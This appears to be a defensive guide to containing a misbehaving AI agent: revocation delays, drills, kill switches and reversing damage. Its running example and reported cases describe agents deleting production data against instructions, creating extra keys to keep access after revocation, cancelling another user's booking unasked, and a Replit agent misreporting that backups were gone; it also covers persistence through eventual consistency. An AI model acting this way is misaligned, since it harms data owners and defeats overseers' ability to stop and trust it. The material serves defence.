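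Until Google announces a fix, Leon recommends treating the deletion of an ordinary API key as taking 30 minutes. During that time, the team can watch the console's graph of requests by credential to see whether requests using the deleted key still succeed. Refused requests are less useful because the graph groups those from all deleted keys under one label, `apikey:UNKNOWN`, so they could come from Dana's agent or from a forgotten program using a key deleted last year.

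### AWS keys: about four seconds

By comparison, AWS takes about four seconds to enforce the deletion of a key or a new denial policy, according to Eduard Agavriloae's *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency*. Agavriloae did the research for the security company OffensAI, and Bug.hr's *Googlevi API ključevi ostaju aktivni i do pola sata nakon brisanja* dates the finding to December 2025. kabinet links to the original study, *Exploiting AWS IAM Eventual Consistency for Persistence*. kabinet also repeated the test for a denial policy and considered the result consistent with Agavriloae's.

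Four seconds is short compared with the two minutes that Dana's team took to decide, but an agent could use that time to create another credential that keeps working after the old one stops. AWS no longer lets a deleted access key create new access keys. When Agavriloae wrote, AWS had not changed the other operations, and an account with enough permissions might still be able to reverse a restriction before it took effect.

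Agavriloae therefore recommends starting with a service control policy, which an administrator sets for the whole organisation and the affected account cannot remove. The team can then delete keys and revoke sessions as usual. Agavriloae expects the policy to block the account immediately but gives no separate measurement, so a company should time this in its own drill.

The same delay affects new credentials. A new AWS key may not work for 5 to 10 seconds or more, according to documentation quoted in *AWS secrets engine*, a thread on the software company HashiCorp's forum. If Dana's replacement key fails at first, that does not necessarily mean someone made a mistake.

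### How many actions fit into the delay

The number of actions an agent can take during a delay is the delay in seconds multiplied by the number of requests it sends each second. The table assumes that the agent sends two requests a second and that the team revokes the credential at exactly 14:12. Each row also assumes that the agent has no other working credential.

| Delay after revocation | Example | Most requests the agent could make | Exposure window in Dana's incident |
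|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | AWS key | 8 | 7 minutes 4 seconds |
| 40 seconds | Slower results at SharePoint | 80 | 7 minutes 40 seconds |
| 5 minutes | Exchange, in many runs | 600 | 12 minutes |
| 16 minutes | Google API key, median | 1,920 | 23 minutes |
| 23 minutes | Google API key, longest | 2,760 | 30 minutes |
| 90 minutes | Ordinary Entra access token, longest | 10,800 | 97 minutes |

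At that speed, the request counts are upper bounds, because some requests fail and an agent often pauses while its model chooses the next step. If 49% of requests succeeded during a 16-minute window, as in Leon's American and European tests, 1,920 attempts would produce about 940 successes.

An agent can also delete more rows than it sends requests, because one request may delete a batch of rows or a whole table. At 25 rows per request, 80 requests would delete 2,000 rows and 1,920 would delete 48,000, more than Dana's agent deleted at 14:05. A script written by the agent could also send far more than two requests a second.

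A company can also use the table to decide what to improve. With an AWS key, detection and decision take up almost the whole window. An alarm at 14:06 instead of 14:10 would save four minutes, while even instant propagation would save only four seconds. With an ordinary Google API key, more than two thirds of the median window comes after the order to revoke it, and a faster alarm wouldn't shorten that part. The company would do better to replace the key with a credential that stops working sooner after it is revoked, and to stop the agent's process while the revocation spreads.

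### What to measure in a drill

Published measurements do not show how long a particular company's agents would keep their access. Its services may cache tokens, its clients may request ordinary tokens, and its staff may take an hour to find the right administrator. The company can measure all of this in a drill, using a test account and harmless actions such as changing a dummy record. It should check its providers' rules on testing and keep the request rate within their limits.

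1. **Prepare the credentials.** Give a test agent one credential of each type that real agents use. Have it create an extra key during the drill without telling the people who will respond.
2. **Start the clock.** Record when the agent performs the first action that ought to trigger an alarm, when the alarm comes and when somebody orders revocation.
3. **Time each revocation separately.** For every credential, record when an administrator revokes it, when a service first refuses it and when a service last accepts it.
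4. **Keep sending requests.** Continue after the first refusal, from more than one location if agents run in several places. For an ordinary Google API key, continue for at least 30 minutes.
5. **Check the logs.** Search for each key after its revocation. The UK Ministry of Justice tells its engineers to do this in CloudTrail after a leak, by filtering the event history by access key.
6. **Restore access.** Record when the person whose login the agent shared can work normally again.

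The results for an invented drill with Dana's timings could look like this:

| Credential | Revoked | First refusal | Last accepted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's AWS session | 14:12:20 | 14:12:22 | 14:12:24 |
| Access token for mail | 14:12:40 | 14:15:10 | 14:17:30 |
| Google API key | 14:13:00 | 14:13:05 | 14:29:00 |
| Extra AWS key created by the agent | 14:31:00 | 14:31:03 | 14:31:04 |

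The exposure window closed at 14:31:04, just over 26 minutes after it opened. The last credential to stop working was one of the fastest to revoke, but the team didn't find it until 19 minutes after the order. If they had searched for new keys immediately, the window would have lasted 24 minutes, until the Google API key stopped working. A company that recorded only the first refusals would have wrongly thought that the Google key stopped working within five seconds.

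One drill is not enough, because delays vary so much between runs. After ten similar runs, there is still about a 9% chance that the next will take longer than all of them. The company should therefore report the longest delay as well as the median, and plan for a delay longer than any it measured. It should also test ordinary and protected Entra tokens separately. It can filter Entra's sign-in logs to see which kind each program received.

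In *This Key Will Self-Destruct*, Honea (2026) proposes that such drills aim to have every leaked credential "dead, or dying" within sixty seconds of being found. "Dying" is too loose, because a deleted Google key could qualify while still working for another 20 minutes. If the company instead measures the time until the last accepted request, the AWS key in the invented drill meets the target once somebody finds it, but the mail token and Google key do not.

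## Stopping the agent and everything it has started

After a team revokes every credential it knows about, the agent's process keeps running. At 14:13 Dana's agent may have no valid token but still be searching her laptop for another key, and the key it made at 14:06 still works. A kill switch is a control outside the agent that stops it and removes its access. The switch must be outside anything the agent can change, because an agent that can edit the switch's settings or restart its own process can undo the stop.

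### What keeps running after revocation

An agent with a shell and a cloud login can start things that do not depend on its own token:

| What the agent started | Why it continues | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| A script on the laptop | It is a separate process and may hold another key | Ending that process and its children |
| A sub-agent | It has its own token | Stopping it and revoking that token |
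| A scheduled job | A scheduler starts it, often under another account | Disabling the schedule |
| A cloud function | It runs under its own role | Disabling the function or denying its role |
| A new access key | It does not depend on the session that created it | Deleting the key |

Datadog Security Labs demonstrates the last of these in an attack on Microsoft Entra. An attacker with a stolen user token adds a secret, set to expire in August 2027, to the template behind a group of agents. The secret works for every agent made from that template, and revoking the stolen token would not affect the secret.

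The NHI Management Group, which publishes guidance on software identities, warns that many security teams discover leftover access only after an agent has completed a second task through a delegated path. It recommends revoking the agent's token, disabling the connector and then invalidating any sessions that came from the agent's identity.

### The order of a stop

For an agent like Dana's, which can reach production both through a gateway and through a shell, a sensible order is:

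1. **Block the tool gateway.** One change there stops every copy of the agent that uses it, and the team can reverse it just as quickly. It comes first because it needs no knowledge of which credentials the agent holds. It does nothing about commands from the shell.
2. **Freeze the process.** On Linux and macOS, an administrator can send a process a signal that suspends it and that the process cannot ignore. The signal reaches only the process it names, so the administrator has to suspend the agent's child processes too, or pause the whole container if the agent runs in one.
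3. **Revoke the credentials.** This comes third because revocation can take minutes to reach every service, and a frozen agent cannot use the delay. It is still necessary, since a script on another machine may hold the same credentials.
4. **Find and revoke what the agent created.** The search comes after the freeze because a running agent can create new keys faster than people can find them.
5. **Save the memory and logs, then end the process.** The frozen process may still hold the agent's instructions, its recent tool calls and the tokens it was using, all of which disappear when the process ends.

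If several people are available, they should do the first three steps at the same time.

Step 2 is harder when the agent runs in a cloud service that manages its own machines. The service may run four copies of the agent, so stopping one leaves three running. Reducing the number of copies to zero may still let requests in progress finish. If the agent runs on its vendor's computers, Dana's company cannot freeze it and must rely on the vendor's stop button and on steps 1 and 3.

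The team has to repeat the search in step 4 until it finds nothing new. It first searches the audit logs from 14:00 for every key, account, role, schedule, function and application consent created under Dana's login. It then searches for anything created under those items that can themselves take actions. The first pass would find the key from 14:06. If somebody had used that key at 14:09 to set up a nightly job, the second pass would find the job, and the third would look for anything created under the job's role. Dana can identify the items she made herself, and the team can disable the doubtful ones until she has looked at them.

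Skipping this step leaves "lingering access", a risk that the Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency associates with failing to decommission an agent's resources securely and on time. Under its standard, government agencies should have kill switches and rollback, and should secure the associated tools, logs and data.

Anyone who can read a copy of the process's memory may be able to take working tokens from it, so the team should store the copy where neither Dana's login nor the agent can reach it.

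### Half-finished work, and when to pause instead

Databases can group changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If a stop interrupts a transaction, the database normally undoes the part already done. Many tasks have no such protection. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new table by copying each batch and then deleting the originals. An abrupt stop leaves some customers in the old table and some in the new one, and perhaps one batch in both. Similarly, if an agent opens a firewall rule for a two-minute test and is stopped before closing it, the rule stays open.

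A pause, or soft stop, lets the agent's program finish the operation in progress but not start another. This is better when the agent seems to be mistaken, the operation is harmless and a partial result would be worse than a complete one. It is the wrong choice when the operation in progress is causing the damage, such as deleting customer rows. A team also should not rely on a pause that the agent carries out itself if the agent may be following an attacker's instructions.

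A frozen process may hold a lock on a database table, which makes other programs wait, and its network connections may time out. Resuming it is also risky, because an agent resumed after an hour may go on deleting rows from a list it made before the freeze, even though people have since changed the data. Restarting the task from the beginning is usually safer.

MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting companies' systems, advises customers to decide in advance what a soft and a hard stop mean for each critical agent. Its kill switch can stop a single request, a session, an agent or everything a customer runs. MuleSoft advertises that a restored agent returns to its exact earlier state "without manual data repair". This can be true only of the agent's own state, because restoring the agent does not finish an operation it left half-completed in somebody else's database.

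### How Okta's switch works

Okta, an identity management company, has a product that lets a company register each AI agent as a separate record. When Okta announced the product, it described a "kill switch" that could instantly revoke all of an agent's access tokens. But in the version available in June 2026, according to Okta's support instructions, an administrator had to manually disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorization server that issued its tokens. This prevented the agent from getting new tokens, but its existing tokens still worked until they expired unless the administrator also revoked them.

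Disabling only the agent's record is therefore not enough. Disabling the authorization server also stops any other programs that rely on it from getting tokens. The switch had no automatic triggers, though Okta planned to add them in a later release. Okta told customers who wanted a near-real-time response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for the person on duty.

Okta has since changed how it treats tokens already issued to some agents. On 2 December 2026 it released a "Runtime Kill Switch" to its Preview environment, where customers try new versions before they reach production, according to Releasebot's *Okta Identity Engine Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The switch works through Okta's Agent Gateway, which passes requests from agents to their tools. When an administrator deactivates an agent, the gateway stops accepting its requests, usually within seconds, even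 if the agent's token has not expired. Okta logs each request the gateway refuses for this reason, so the team can see whether the agent is still sending them.

According to Okta's documentation, this applies only to agents that route their requests through the gateway. Deactivation also leaves the agent's own credentials in place, although a reactivated agent has to authenticate again to get a new token.

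### How Microsoft's compares

In Entra, an administrator can disable one agent's identity or its blueprint, the template from which a company creates related agents. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains that a disabled agent can no longer authenticate or receive new tokens. Like Okta's older switch, this does not by itself revoke an access token the agent already holds.

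Whether to disable a single agent or its blueprint depends on what has gone wrong. If one agent misbehaves, disabling it leaves the others running. Compass Security (2026) found in tests that only the blueprint can hold credentials such as secrets and certificates. If somebody has stolen the blueprint's secret, disabling one agent is not enough, because the thief can use the secret to act as another.

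In an emergency, disabling the blueprint is better than deleting it. After a deletion, Microsoft removes the blueprint's agents in a background task that may run hours or days later. Disabling also leaves every record in place for the investigation.

Microsoft also offers policies that refuse tokens to all of a company's agents. It recommends first running them in a mode that only reports what they would have blocked, so a company needs to prepare them before an incident. A policy aimed at agent identities would not cover an agent set up like Dana's. EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation, records a clarification that such policies do not apply when an agent acts on behalf of a user, because the user is the subject of the token. The team would instead need a policy that stops agents from acting for users by blocking users from signing in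 to them.

Entra also makes it easier to stop an agent than to restart it. An agent's sponsor, a person the company names as accountable for it, can disable the agent, but only an owner or administrator can enable it again. This is a good design for any kill switch because it lets many people stop an agent without letting all of them reverse each other's stops.

### A draft for revoking a whole tree of agents

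Neither product's switch automatically finds the sub-agents that an agent has started across several companies' systems. Chen and Su (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation*, propose a standard request for this. Both work at China Mobile. Their draft adds an address, `/agent/revoke`, to the authorization server. Where the existing revocation endpoint accepts one token and Parecki's proposal names a user, this request names an agent. For Dana's agent it could look like this:

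```json
{
  "agent_id": "coding-agent-7",
  "reason": {
    "code": "SECURITY_INCIDENT",
    "description": "Deleted customer rows"
  },
  "cascade_depth": -1,
  "context": {
    "operator": "security-team",
    "request_id": "incident-1412"
  },
  "revoke_all_tokens": true
}
```

The agent, the reason and `cascade_depth` are required. A depth of 0 revokes only the named agent, and −1 also revokes every level of sub-agents below it. Optional fields allow milder measures. `revoke_for_duration` suspends the agent for a set number of seconds, and two others remove only some of its permissions. For example, a team could suspend Dana's agent for ten minutes, or remove its write permission but let it keep reading.

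The reply lists the agents affected, the number of tokens revoked and any failures. This makes it more useful in an emergency than the existing endpoint's uninformative reply. In Chen and Su's example, one request revokes an agent, three sub-agents and 15 tokens.

To revoke a tree of agents, the server has to know which agent started which. Chen and Su's draft does not specify how the server learns this or how it reaches sub-agents registered with another company's server. A sub-agent could also start another while the server is working through the tree, unless the server first stops issuing tokens to the whole group. If network-agent-2 also works for a colleague of Dana's, an unlimited cascade would revoke all its tokens and interrupt that work. The revocation request does not cover access keys or scheduled jobs, and services that check signed tokens without asking the issuer would still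 accept revoked ones.

Chen and Su left the security considerations section as "TBD". Their draft was an individual submission due to expire on 29 October 2026, so it has lapsed unless they have renewed it. According to IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a separate draft from July, no existing standard can revoke a whole tree of delegations in under a second.

### When software should stop an agent by itself

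Dana's team took seven minutes to order revocation, and her agent did all its damage in the first three minutes. An automatic trigger could have acted at 14:05, but it would sometimes stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

Let *C* be the cost of a wrong stop, *D* the cost of missing a harmful agent and *p* the probability that this agent is doing harm. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and carrying on has an expected cost of *pD*. Stopping is cheaper when:

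*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*)

If wrongly stopping an agent costs $2,000 in lost work and failing to stop a harmful one costs $98,000, the company should stop the agent when the probability that it is harmful exceeds 2%. At a probability of 5%, stopping it costs $1,900 on average and letting it run costs $4,900, so the company should stop it even though it is very probably harmless.

The formula assumes that a stop prevents all the harm. At 14:10 the customer rows were already gone, so *D* should include only the damage still to come. If a stop would prevent half of the $98,000, the threshold rises to about 3.9%.

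A threshold of 2% sounds easy to reach, but an alarm can fall below it if the base rate is low. A detector of harmful sessions with the earlier illustrative rates (95% caught, 1% wrongly flagged) would give:

| | 1 session in 1,000 is harmful | 1 session in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a flagged session is harmful | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| Cost of wrong stops per 10,000 sessions | About $200,000 | About $200,000 |
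| Harm prevented per 10,000 sessions | About $931,000 | About $93,000 |

With the rarer harm, a company that stopped every flagged agent would lose more than it saved. But if the software only pauses the agent until somebody has looked, and a wrong pause costs $100, the threshold falls to about 0.1% and the same alarm justifies a pause. MuleSoft similarly argues for reversible stops because people act earlier on a suspicion when a mistake wastes only seconds.

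In *Securing the MCP, Part Two*, Graham (2026) built a working trigger for ending sessions in a hospital-like system. An agent requests sensitive patient records through an MCP server, and the clinician must approve each request on a second device. After three refusals in a row, the server sends a `session-revoked` event, and IBM's identity service ends all the clinician's sessions. Graham's diagram gives 30 to 75 seconds for the whole cycle, but in his lab it took about 30 seconds or less.

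The trigger is in the MCP server, outside the agent, so it still works if the company replaces the agent. But it stops the person along with the agent. If a faulty agent keeps requesting records it should not have, a clinician who correctly refuses three times loses access to the clinical record system. A wrong stop there could cost far more than $2,000. Graham points out that the program receiving the event can call any other interface instead, so a company could have it disable only the agent.

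The trigger can also fail unnoticed. If a developer writes the event's time in milliseconds instead of seconds, the receiving software returns a response accepting the event but never signs or delivers it. The failure shows up only as a line in a log, so a company should test the whole path from the refusals to the end of the session.

The case for human judgement is strongest when the stop is broad. A rule that flags mass deletions would flag a planned clean-up as readily as an accident, but a colleague may know which it is. A faulty rule can also stop every agent in a company at once, and anyone who learns the rule can trigger it on purpose. MuleSoft's software flags suspicious agents automatically but, according to the company's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, quarantines them only after a person has reviewed the case. The quarantine cuts the agent off from its AI model at every connection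 where the customer has installed the quarantine policy. Without its model, the agent cannot choose a next step, but a script it has already started can go on deleting.

Some kinds of harm happen too fast for a person to stop. The agent in the PocketOS incident needed nine seconds, which is too short for a reviewer to read an alarm, understand it and act. Some automatic systems are also too slow. Microsoft monitors Entra's agents for six kinds of unusual behaviour, such as a spike in sign-ins, but classes all six as offline detections, which it calculates after the event. According to the software company AdminDroid, a company can have Entra block high-risk agents automatically. This would help against an attack that lasts for days, but probably not against a deletion that lasts a minute.

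Software should therefore take narrow, reversible steps automatically, such as pausing one agent or refusing one kind of request, and leave it to people to disable a person's account or every agent in the company. If a single action could cause the whole loss, as the deletion at 14:05 did, even an instant trigger may come too late, so requiring approval before the action is better protection.

### The Salesloft Drift revocation

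In August 2025 several companies had to revoke one AI product's OAuth tokens for hundreds of customers. The product was Drift, Salesloft's chatbot, which talked to visitors on companies' websites and held tokens for those companies' other systems, especially the customer database service Salesforce. Attackers stole the tokens and used them directly. Cutting off their access was much the same task as cutting off an agent acting by itself.

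| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March–June | An attacker has access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code |
| 8–18 August | The attacker uses stolen Drift tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce systems |
| 9 August | The attacker reads email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce |
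| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare, one of the victims |
| 28 August | Google confirms the theft of email tokens, revokes them and disables Drift's connection to Workspace |
| 28 August | Salesforce blocks Drift from its platform and from Slack |
| By 3 September | Salesloft has replaced the keys it manages for customers |

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google's investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), gives the dates of the thefts and of the first revocation. Larsen later told The Record (*Salesloft*) that Google knew of at least 700 victims. CyberScoop reported that Drift could connect to 58 outside tools, and Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the attackers also had valid tokens for services such as Slack, Amazon's storage, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

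The revocation on 20 August came 12 days after the first known theft and covered only Salesforce. Krebs on Security points out that Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce without mentioning the stolen tokens, so customers had no reason to look at Drift's other connections. The email tokens stayed valid for another eight days, until Google found that the attacker had used them too. Larsen and colleagues then advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

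Cloudflare (2025) published a timeline of the attack, precise to the second. The attacker first entered Cloudflare's Salesforce system on 12 August and spent several days measuring how much data it held. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, then deleted the record of the export job. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs. The central revocation came three days after the copying, too late to protect any of that data, and Cloudflare learned of the problem three days after that.

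The stolen text also contained credentials that customers had pasted into support requests. Cloudflare searched its copy of the data and replaced 104 of its own API tokens, with no sign that anyone had misused them. It also disabled Drift's user account, revoked the application's identifier and secrets, and removed Salesloft's software from its systems. It disconnected every other outside service from Salesforce until each had new secrets.

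After Salesloft, the vendor, replaced all the keys under its control, companies that managed their own API keys for Drift still had to revoke them by hand, according to CPO Magazine.

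## Reversing changes to data, accounts and infrastructure settings

After the security team stopped Dana's agent and revoked its credentials, 40,000 customer rows are still missing and the firewall rule is still open. The team has to reverse the agent's changes without removing Dana's fix or the changes customers have made since 14:05.

### What a team can undo, offset or neither

In classical AI planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the state before it, according to *POLAR* (2026), a study of preventing harmful tool calls by agents. Opening a firewall rule is reversible because someone can close it again. A card payment isn't, because a refund leaves two entries on the customer's statement. The refund is a compensating action, which offsets an earlier action that can't be undone directly. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a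 host agents* (2026) explains that compensation restores a state that is equivalent only under a coarser comparison. After a refund, the states match if we compare the customer's balance and ignore the transaction history.

For other actions, even compensation achieves little. The recipient of an email still knows what it said after an apology, and a company can't replace leaked home addresses the way it can replace leaked passwords.

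| Agent's action | What a team can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes rows that exist in a backup | Put them back | Anything that went wrong while they were missing |
| Opens a firewall rule | Close it | The effects of any connection made while it was open |
| Starts an expensive cloud machine | Shut it down | The bill for the time it ran |
| Charges a customer's card | Refund the charge | Two entries on the statement, and perhaps a fee |
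| Sends an email | Send a correction | The first message |
| Publishes customer data | Take the page down | Copies that other people have made |

Some actions can be undone only for a limited time. *NaSh* (2025), a proposal for a command shell run by a language model, suggests that services return an "undo context" with each response, giving the deadline for undoing the action and the information needed to do it. If one service calls others, it would pass on the earliest deadline among them. An agent's software could then ask for approval before taking an action that can't be undone or has a very short deadline.

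A company can classify its agents' actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, as the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends. The same action can fall into different classes at different companies. Deleting rows, for example, is reversible only if someone has kept a copy.

Whether an action can be reversed also depends on who is trying to reverse it. On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported on an Australian who had asked the AI agent OpenClaw whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, the booking system did not check whether a user was allowed to cancel other people's reservations. The agent tried cancelling the reservation of the person at the top of the list, and the user moved from fourth place to third. He then asked the agent to put the person back.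 It replied that it couldn't and that the person would have to rejoin the list.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said in a notice about the case the next day that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. The gym's staff or software supplier may have been able to restore the place, since they control the system. Rejoining would presumably have put the person, who had been first, at the bottom of the list.

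### Accounts come first

The team should reverse changes to accounts before it restores any data. If it restores the customer rows at 14:20 while the key from 14:06 still works, the agent or a script it started can delete them again at 14:21, and might also delete the backups. The team should reverse the firewall rule second, because the rule may be letting outsiders in and takes only a moment to undo. Somebody can prepare the data recovery at the same time, as long as the agent's credentials cannot reach the copy.

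The search for everything the agent created gives the team a list to work through:

| Change to an account | How to reverse it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| New user | Disable it, and delete it after the investigation | What the user created or shared |
| New access key | Deactivate it, then delete it | Every request made with it |
| Role grant | Remove it | Whether the agent also changed what the role permits |
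| Application consent | Withdraw it and revoke the application's tokens | Whether the agent registered the application itself |
| New recovery phone number or email address | Restore the old one | Whether anybody has used it to reset a password |

Where a service allows it, disabling is a better first step than deleting because the team can undo it. If the team disables a suspicious key that turns out to belong to Dana's deployment tool, they can reactivate it, but they usually can't recover a deleted key.

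Role grants are easy to overlook because they add nothing to the list of users or keys. If the agent had made an old test account an administrator, the account would keep its name and creation date. The team needs to compare the current members of each important role with those from before 14:00, and restore any grants the agent removed. Application consents are also commonly missed. An application may hold its own refresh token, so changing Dana's password does not necessarily end its access.

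Returning the whole account system to its state at 14:04 would remove the new key, but it could also bring back sessions and credentials that the team has revoked since 14:12. Restoring an ordinary database can do the same if an application stores its API keys or sessions there. After any such restoration, the team has to repeat the revocations before it reconnects the system.

### Infrastructure: returning to a recorded configuration

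Many companies describe their servers, networks and permissions in text files, and a tool creates whatever the files describe. Engineers call this infrastructure as code. A version-control system keeps every earlier version of the files, so the company has a record of what its settings should be. Any difference between the record and the live settings is called drift. To reverse a change:

1. The team chooses a recorded version that it trusts.
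2. The tool reads the live settings from the cloud provider and compares them with that version.
3. The tool lists the changes that would make the two match.
4. A person checks the list and approves it, and the tool makes the changes.

For Dana's firewall, the list could look like this:

```
production-network firewall
    keep      allow port 443 from anywhere
    remove    allow port 22 from anywhere
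```

Port 443 carries ordinary encrypted web traffic, and port 22 is usually used for remote logins. The port 22 rule is live but missing from the record, so the tool proposes to remove it. A company that compares its live rules with the record every minute could have found the rule by 14:09, a minute before the alarm.

The comparison can miss some of the agent's changes. A coding agent edits files, which may include the ones that describe the firewall. If Dana's agent had added the rule there first, the tool would have found no drift. The team should therefore use a version of the files from before 14:00 and review every later change to them. Many tools also compare only the resources they manage, so they would miss a new server that the agent had created directly. The provider's list of resources or its audit log should show it.

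Changes that engineers make to settings by hand in an emergency also count as drift. If Dana had repaired her fault by hand at 14:07, reapplying the earlier configuration would have undone her repair.

Another reason step 4 needs a careful reader is that some settings cannot be changed in place, so the tool deletes the resource and creates a new one. This is usually harmless for a web server, but a new database is empty, because reapplying a configuration restores only the database's settings, not its contents.

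### Data: snapshots, object versions and point-in-time recovery

A snapshot preserves a whole disk or database as it was at one moment. Many storage systems make snapshots quickly by keeping the existing data in place and writing later changes elsewhere. Restoring a snapshot can only return the data to the moment it was taken. If Dana's company takes one every night at 02:00, restoring the latest would lose twelve hours of work.

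Object versioning keeps the earlier version of a file in a storage service when a program overwrites it. When a program deletes a file, the service typically hides it behind a marker, and removing the marker restores the file. A team can restore one file without changing others, but can't use object versioning to restore individual rows inside a database.

Point-in-time recovery is the most useful method for Dana's customer table. The database system keeps occasional full copies and a log of every change in between. To return to 14:04, it loads the last full copy made before then and repeats the logged changes up to that time. The team can choose almost any moment covered by the logs the company still has, often days or weeks back.

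None of these methods helps if the agent can delete the copies, so the company should keep at least one set under an account that neither Dana's login nor the agent can access. It should also practise restoring, because a large database can take hours to recover and the company may not discover that its backups are incomplete until it tries to restore them.

An agent can be wrong about whether data can be restored, so its description of the backups doesn't replace a test. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who was building an application with it and had told it to change nothing. According to Lemkin's posts, reproduced by LatestLY, the agent said it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. He later reported that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as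 manual and adds that Lemkin suspected the agent had either invented its answer or not known about the available options.

The Stack found the correct answer in Replit's quick-start documentation, which said that a rollback also reversed database changes and discarded everything after the chosen checkpoint, including the user's own edits. Lemkin got his data back, but in Dana's case a rollback would also have removed her fix. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced improvements to the rollback system, automatic separation of development and production databases, and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

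### Restoring the rows without losing later work

Suppose that between the deletion and 14:40, customers make 3,000 changes, such as new orders and corrected addresses. Restoring the whole database to 14:04 would bring back the 40,000 rows but erase those changes. It can also break Dana's release. If her fix added a column to a table at 14:07, the restored table would lack that column, and the new code that uses it would fail.

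Under the Digital Transformation Agency's standard, rollback should restore the "last known safe state". Dana's company has no single moment that qualifies, because its customer table was last intact at 14:04 and its application was faulty until 14:07.

The team can keep both by restoring to a side copy, a separate database that customers do not use:

1. Restore the copy to 14:04, or better, to the last moment before the deletion.
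2. Make a list of the rows that the agent deleted. The joined record of actions identifies the request, and the database's change log should show which rows it removed.
3. Insert those rows into the live table, skipping any that already exist there.
4. Count the restored rows and check that orders and invoices still point to the right customers.

In SQL, the language most databases use, step 3 could be:

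```sql
INSERT INTO customers
SELECT old.*
FROM restored_customers AS old
JOIN agent_deletions AS d
  ON d.customer_id = old.customer_id
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM customers AS live
  WHERE live.customer_id = old.customer_id
);
```

This assumes that the team has loaded the old table into the live database as `restored_customers` and listed the agent's deletions in `agent_deletions`. The team needs the list because the agent may not have deleted every missing row. If 12 people closed their accounts at 14:20, their rows are also in `restored_customers` and missing from the live table, so a command that reinserted every missing row would restore their records too.

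If Dana's release did add a column, the command also has to supply a value for it. Deleting the customers may have automatically deleted their orders too, and the team has to restore those after the customers. Some systems send a welcome message whenever a row appears in the customer table, so somebody should switch that off before inserting 40,000 rows.

The side copy works well because the agent damaged one table in one request. If it had scattered thousands of changes across the database, the team might do better to restore everything to 14:04, check that the 3,000 later changes still make sense, and repeat them from the log.

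Attribution determines what the team reverses in each of the four cases:

| Time | Action | Evidence of who acted | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | Delete rows | Request identifier links it to the agent | Reinsert the rows |
| 14:06 | Create access key | Request identifier links it to the agent | Delete the key |
| 14:07 | Deploy release | Token identifier links it to Dana's deployment tool | Keep the release |
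| 14:08 | Open firewall rule | Time only | Close the rule and ask Dana |

The team can't prove from the joined record who opened the firewall, but it can close the rule without waiting for proof. If the rule is part of Dana's release, closing it may interrupt something for a few minutes until she explains. Leaving it open would expose the production network until the investigation ends if the agent added it. Not knowing who made the release would be a bigger problem, because removing the release would bring back a known fault.

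### Later changes that relied on the agent's

Most of the 3,000 customer changes have nothing to do with the missing rows, but some happened only because the rows were missing. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, have a notation for this kind of dependency. They write *a* ⇝ *b* if information or state from event *a* influenced event *b*, and add a star if the influence may have passed through several steps. They use it to trace an effect back to its causes. A team reversing the deletion *w* needs to go forwards and review the set:

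{*e* : *w* ⇝* *e*}

This is every event that the deletion influenced, directly or indirectly. In Dana's case it might include:

| Later event | Why it depends on the deletion | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A customer registers again at 14:15 | The old account had disappeared | Merge the two accounts and keep the new orders |
| A billing program runs at 14:20 | It skipped the missing customers | Run it again for those customers only |
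| Dana's release recalculates regional discounts | It counted too few customers in each region | Keep the release and repeat the calculation |
| Finance receives a sales report by email at 14:30 | Its totals are too low | Send a corrected report |

Automatically reversing everything in this set would be a mistake, because the customer who registered again may have placed a real order, and only one part of Dana's release depended on the missing rows. A person has to review each item, which is practical for 60 changes but not for 3,000.

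The emailed report is an example of what *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) calls phantom compensation, where someone reverses an effect but an outside consequence of it remains. After the team restores the rows, the database is correct, but the finance department is still working with the wrong totals.

Finding these dependencies is hard because many databases log every write but not every read. The log shows that the discounts changed at 14:07, but not that the calculation had read the customer table. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a proposed protocol for agent systems, records dependencies while the agents work. It keeps a graph of the steps in a task, and when one step fails, it notifies the later steps that relied on it. It doesn't track activity outside the system, such as a customer viewing a page in a browser. To trace that activity, the team has to work out which programs and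 pages normally read the customer table and check what each did between 14:05 and the restoration.

### Compensating transactions

A long database transaction can hold up everyone else who needs the same data. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a transaction into a saga, a sequence of smaller transactions that each have a compensating action that undoes it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents, using the example of a trip that needs a flight, a hotel and a car.

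If *T*₁, *T*₂ and *T*₃ are the three bookings and *C*₁ and *C*₂ cancel the first two, a successful saga is *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃. If the car booking fails, the saga becomes:

*T*₁, *T*₂, *C*₂, *C*₁

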